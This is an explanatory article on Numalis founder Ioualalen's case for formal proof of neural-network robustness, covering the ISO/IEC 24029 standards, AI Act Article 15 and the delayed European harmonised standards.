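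Even a well-chosen specification has to be written in a form the tools accept. CEA-List has warned that validation tools don't handle everything specification languages can express. A new version of the competition's standard format, released in 2026, narrows this gap by allowing properties that involve several networks or compare several runs of one network.

Rounding, the subject of Ioualalen's doctoral work, can also affect whether a proof holds. Many verifiers are built as if computers calculated with real numbers exactly. Ladner and colleagues note that a case very close to the decision boundary can change from safe to unsafe depending on how the software carries out the calculation. A proof with a comfortable margin will still hold, but in a critical system someone should calculate that margin for the actual hardware.

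### Why language models are harder

Language models are hard to verify partly because they are much larger than the networks in these proofs, and partly because a small change to a text can change its meaning. A picture of a runway still shows a runway if one pixel is a shade lighter, but adding the word "not" to an instruction can reverse its meaning. The MLEAP Consortium wrote in 2024 that most tools could not easily process language models because nobody had properly defined local robustness for them. That helps explain why Numalis still classed its own language work as research.

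Researchers have proved properties of small parts of language systems. In the safeNLP benchmark, a language model turns a sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a network with only about 4,000 parameters sorts the lists into two classes. One version recognises when people ask whether they are talking to a machine, so that a chatbot can answer truthfully, as EU law requires. The designers generate rewordings of each sentence and draw a box around the resulting lists. The verifier must prove that every point in the box gets the right class.

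A proof of this kind could support a filter placed in front of a chatbot. It wouldn't cover a rewording that falls outside the box, or anything the chatbot writes. Verifying the chatbot's replies would require a precise definition of an acceptable reply, which is a harder version of the runway problem. Ioualalen's case for mathematical proof is therefore much stronger for a collision-avoidance network with five inputs than for a general-purpose assistant.

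## How does he think standards and European companies can make the AI Act workable?

Before anyone can prove that a network is robust, someone has to decide which disturbances it must withstand. Ioualalen's company, Numalis, wants industry to decide this through technical standards. It argues on its standards page that regulation provides a framework for trust but "will not define technical requirements that only the industry can establish". Standards then link each legal objective to requirements that companies can meet with current techniques. This is a company text, but it is probably close to his view because much of it concerns his own standards work.

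The European Commission's research centre, the JRC, also gives standards the role of defining how to meet the AI Act's requirements in practice. Legislators would struggle to write one noise limit that suited both a heart monitor and a gas valve. But the word "only" goes too far, because university researchers built many of the leading verification tools and public laboratories test AI systems. Engineers in industry may know best what a network can achieve, but that doesn't entitle them to decide how much risk the public should accept.

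### From Article 15 to the evidence

Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, but gives no figure for "appropriate". The systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults within the system or its surroundings.

Harmonised standards are meant to fill that gap. These are European standards that the Commission requests and then cites in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, so authorities assume it meets the legal duties the standard covers. Only harmonised standards carry this benefit, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). A company may comply in another way, but it must then justify its method.

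Suppose a gas supplier wants a neural network to decide when to close a safety valve, based on pressure, temperature and flow. The Act treats safety components in gas supply as high-risk. On Ioualalen's model, the evidence would develop like this:

1. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of robustness.
2. A harmonised standard turns this into tasks, such as listing the likely sensor faults and checking how the network responds to each.
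3. ISO/IEC 24029-2 provides a method for some of those checks. The engineer specifies a region of inputs, say pressures from 4 to 5 bar with readings wrong by up to 1%, and the required answer, "keep the valve open".
4. A verification tool returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.
5. The engineer records the region, the required answer and the result in the technical documentation, with the reasons for choosing 1%.

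An assessor can now ask something specific, such as whether an old sensor stays within 1% in winter. But the harmonised standard in the second step doesn't exist yet. The assessor may also work for the gas supplier or its software provider, because the Act lets providers do their own checks for most of the high-risk uses it lists. Outside assessment by a notified body applies mainly to some biometric systems and to products such as medical devices.

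Article 15 of the AI Act doesn't require explainability reports or formal proof. Numalis overstates the duty on its home page, where it offers to validate models formally under ISO/IEC 24029-2 and to produce "the explainability reports required by Article 15".

### The three parts of ISO/IEC 24029

Ioualalen edits the whole series in a working group of SC 42, the international standards committee for AI. Numalis describes his role as helping to reach international consensus and promoting the results. An editor influences the wording, but national standards bodies vote on the text, so he can't impose a method alone.

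Part 1, published in March 2021, gives an overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods (ISO, 2021). It sets out a workflow, from stating robustness goals to deciding whether the system meets them. Numalis' *Publication of the ISO 24029-1* presents it as the first AI standard "pushed by France". Strictly, it is a technical report that gives background information, so a company can't certify a product against it.

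Part 2 covers formal methods and came out in August 2023 (ISO, 2023). Numalis' standards page dates the first two parts to 2019 and 2021, both about two years too early. Part 2 does contain requirements. Anyone who uses a stability criterion must define at least the region of inputs, the range of outputs and the property they expect to hold. Two networks can be compared fairly only if they perform the same task and the criterion covers the same region and proves the same objective for both. A vendor therefore can't fairly compare its result for a slight disturbance with a competitor's result for a severe one.

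These clauses don't specify how large the region must be, or for what share of test pictures a proof must succeed. Two developers could both follow the method correctly even if one proved stability against a change of one shade and the other against a change of ten. The text is much more cautious than Numalis' advertising. It states that a local proof doesn't extend to other samples, and describes formal methods as complementary to other techniques.

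Part 3 covers statistical methods. The draft is dated 8 December 2025 (ISO, 2025), and ISO members voted on it until 28 April 2026. ISO still listed Part 3 as under development in mid-2026.

The draft gives no general threshold. It requires the tester to set one before the assessment and justify it by the task and context. Suppose a detector is right 95% of the time in clear weather and 80% in fog, a drop of 15 percentage points. It counts as robust if the threshold is a drop of 20 points, but not if it is 10. The draft also lets a developer who sets no threshold at the start choose one during development, after measuring baseline performance. That could tempt a company to pick a threshold its network already meets.

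One clause of the draft covers the subject of Ioualalen's doctorate. Engineers who move a network to new hardware are to consider how changes in arithmetic and the reordering of numerical expressions affect its robustness. An assessor following this clause would look for the kind of error that made the Patriot's clock drift.

### The European standards in late 2026

In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI. Their joint committee, JTC 21, missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), the Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that the Official Journal had cited EN 18286, a quality management standard. This was the first citation, 41 months after the request. The standard covers how a company organises its work and doesn't specify how much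 disturbance a network must withstand.

Ioualalen contributes to another JTC 21 project, the AI trustworthiness framework. StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements* describes the framework as the committee's response to five of the Commission's requests, on logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The plan has since changed. Guidance from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, mentions a planned second part covering both accuracy and robustness. By July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed three parts, on logging, transparency and human oversight. Robustness now has a separate fifth part, with a start date of 4 August 2026 according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project notice from the German standards body.

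The committee had worked on robustness before, but the standard that matters most to Ioualalen's argument is still at an early formal stage. DIN gives the same start date for the part on accuracy, while CEN's *prEN 18282*, on cybersecurity, had already gone out for public comment in May.

| Duty in Article 15 | Planned European standard | Latest recorded stage |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | EN 18229-4 | Project began 4 August 2026 |
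| Robustness | EN 18229-5 | Project began 4 August 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | EN 18282 | Public enquiry began 7 May 2026 |

The EU has therefore postponed the duties. Its *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, cites the late standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. Rules for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Rules for AI built into regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the change entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first old deadline.

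### Objections to relying on standards

The delay is the most obvious problem. If companies need a standard to know what the law requires, a late one leaves them uncertain or, as has now happened, stops the law from applying. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) sets out emergency measures, including publishing standards without a separate formal vote if the public enquiry succeeds. The two bodies call them exceptional and temporary. In the meantime, a company can use ISO/IEC 24029-2 or AESIA's guide to prepare evidence, but neither provides a presumption of conformity.

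More time may not be enough. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the omnibus made mostly cosmetic changes and that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding. If she is right, Ioualalen's remedy is incomplete, because a good standard can clarify a duty but not remove it. His position depends on the duties being sound and companies mainly lacking a practical way to meet them. That seems right for robustness, since few people would defend a safety valve that fails when a sensor reading is slightly wrong.

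Faster procedures also make it more important to know who writes the standards. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, took up a complaint about access to this information. According to the Ombudsman, the complainant asked the Commission in May 2025 for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and the agendas and minutes of one of its working groups. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to secure more transparency from the standards bodies.

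Ioualalen's affiliation is public, since his company advertises his role, but it can still have influence when everyone knows about it. Participation from outside industry helps, and the European trade union confederation follows the committee's work. But Numalis' claim that "only the industry" can set technical requirements gives such groups little reason to expect a say in setting the numbers.

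The lack of thresholds is a more serious weakness. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that a system's robustness depends on which aspect of performance must stay stable, which disturbances the system must withstand and where it operates. The paper finds that the planned European standards, which apply across all sectors, aren't yet detailed enough for choosing tests and measures, and proposes adding more context-specific layers.

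The ISO texts can be defended because no single number would suit every neural network. A general standard can still make developers state their region and threshold, but this helps only if somebody, such as a buyer or regulator, has the authority and knowledge to reject weak choices. A provider that assesses its own system may simply write a good justification for a weak threshold. Ioualalen's approach would be more convincing with sector standards that set the minimum disturbances a system must tolerate, such as sensor errors for a gas valve.

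ISO standards may also fit the AI Act poorly, because ISO writes them for a world market and not for European law. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024), from the trade union confederation ETUC, reports that JTC 21 declined to develop its trustworthiness and risk management standards jointly with ISO and IEC because of the specific European context. Numalis still expects the robustness requirements to "heavily rely" on Ioualalen's series.

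Both are possible, because a European standard could specify what a company must show and refer to ISO/IEC 24029-2 for one way to show it. JTC 21 worked with the international committee on part 2 and planned to adopt the text unchanged as a European standard. However, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2* records no stage after January 2023. Even if adopted, the standard would create a presumption of conformity only if the Official Journal cited it. Numalis says only that following the ISO standards brings a company "closer" to conformity.

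### The part for European companies

Numalis thinks European firms should write the standards, supply tools that customers can run on infrastructure under European control, and help prepare the assessors. The company takes part in NoLeFa, a European project that helps prepare notified bodies for AI. Assessors need this preparation because those who are used to test reports have to learn how to read a proof, including an inconclusive one.

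Ioualalen also has ambitions outside Europe. In his statement on the 2023 funding round, he described North America and Asia as driving the market's growth. International standards suit those ambitions because evidence is more useful if a customer in Japan recognises it than if only a French ministry does. Numalis makes the same argument about market access on its standards page.

The case for sovereignty is strongest in defence. To verify a network in full, a tool needs access to its weights, and a missile maker can't safely send those to a foreign cloud service. A foreign government could also restrict exports of a tool halfway through a decades-long programme. Numalis promises defence customers "strategic autonomy", and MBDA, a missile maker and Numalis shareholder, used similar language when it invested.

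According to Shephard Media's *MBDA looks to grow AI technology validation*, MBDA believed that Numalis had the first software for formally validating AI applications. It valued the company's products as "sovereign" and wanted to work with it on trustworthy AI for aerospace, naval and defence systems. MBDA's chief executive, Éric Béranger, expected Numalis to supply essential building blocks for validating, and eventually certifying, AI in missiles. MBDA, a customer and shareholder of Numalis, also contributed to the international standards programme that Numalis led.

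European ownership doesn't make a proof more accurate, though. Depending on a small local firm is also risky, since it could fail or be sold to a foreign buyer. A better safeguard would be to have several tools that can check the same network, including French alternatives such as CEA-List's PyRAT. That would also reduce the risk that a vendor shapes a standard around its product.

The text of part 2 is somewhat reassuring about that danger, because it covers solvers, model checking and reachability analysis as well as abstract interpretation, which Numalis uses. Ioualalen also edits the part on statistical methods, which compete with formal proof for customers' budgets. A company trying to capture the standard would have written something narrower. But Numalis also helps prepare the assessors, who should learn from competitors' tools too. EN 18229-5 should accept any method that meets the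 same evidence requirements.

Changes in the law can also weaken demand for compliance services. Numalis offers to certify key staff under Article 4, which originally required companies to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The European Union's omnibus reduced this to a duty to take measures that support the development of AI literacy.

### Where the Act does not directly apply

The Act mostly doesn't impose direct duties on defence and aviation, two of Numalis' main sectors. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so MBDA doesn't need a harmonised standard to put a neural network in a missile. Its interest in proof comes from its customers and the consequences of failure, which suggests that demand for Ioualalen's methods doesn't depend on the Act.

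Under Article 2(2), only a few of the Act's provisions apply to civil aviation products, because certain sector laws already govern them. The Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components, but the rules manufacturers must follow are the aviation ones. EASA is developing those rules, and in November 2025 it opened a consultation on NPA 2025-07, its first regulatory proposal on AI trustworthiness. The proposal includes detailed specifications and ways to comply with them. An aircraft maker could use ISO/IEC 24029-2 to produce some of the evidence, but EASA would decide whether that evidence was enough.

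The omnibus has extended this sector-based approach by moving machinery out of the full high-risk regime and requiring the Commission to write the same protections into machinery law (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). This change fits Ioualalen's model fairly well, because a method for checking robustness can serve several laws. It also makes the standards more important than the Act itself for many industrial firms.

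Banking is a harder case. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, so Numalis' banking customers have direct duties, but proofs of stability do little to show that a lender treats applicants fairly. Energy is a better match because the Act covers safety components in electricity supply, and the neural networks used for control there may have only a few sensor inputs, which makes them easier to verify. Companies that supply such systems have until December 2027 to prepare their evidence.
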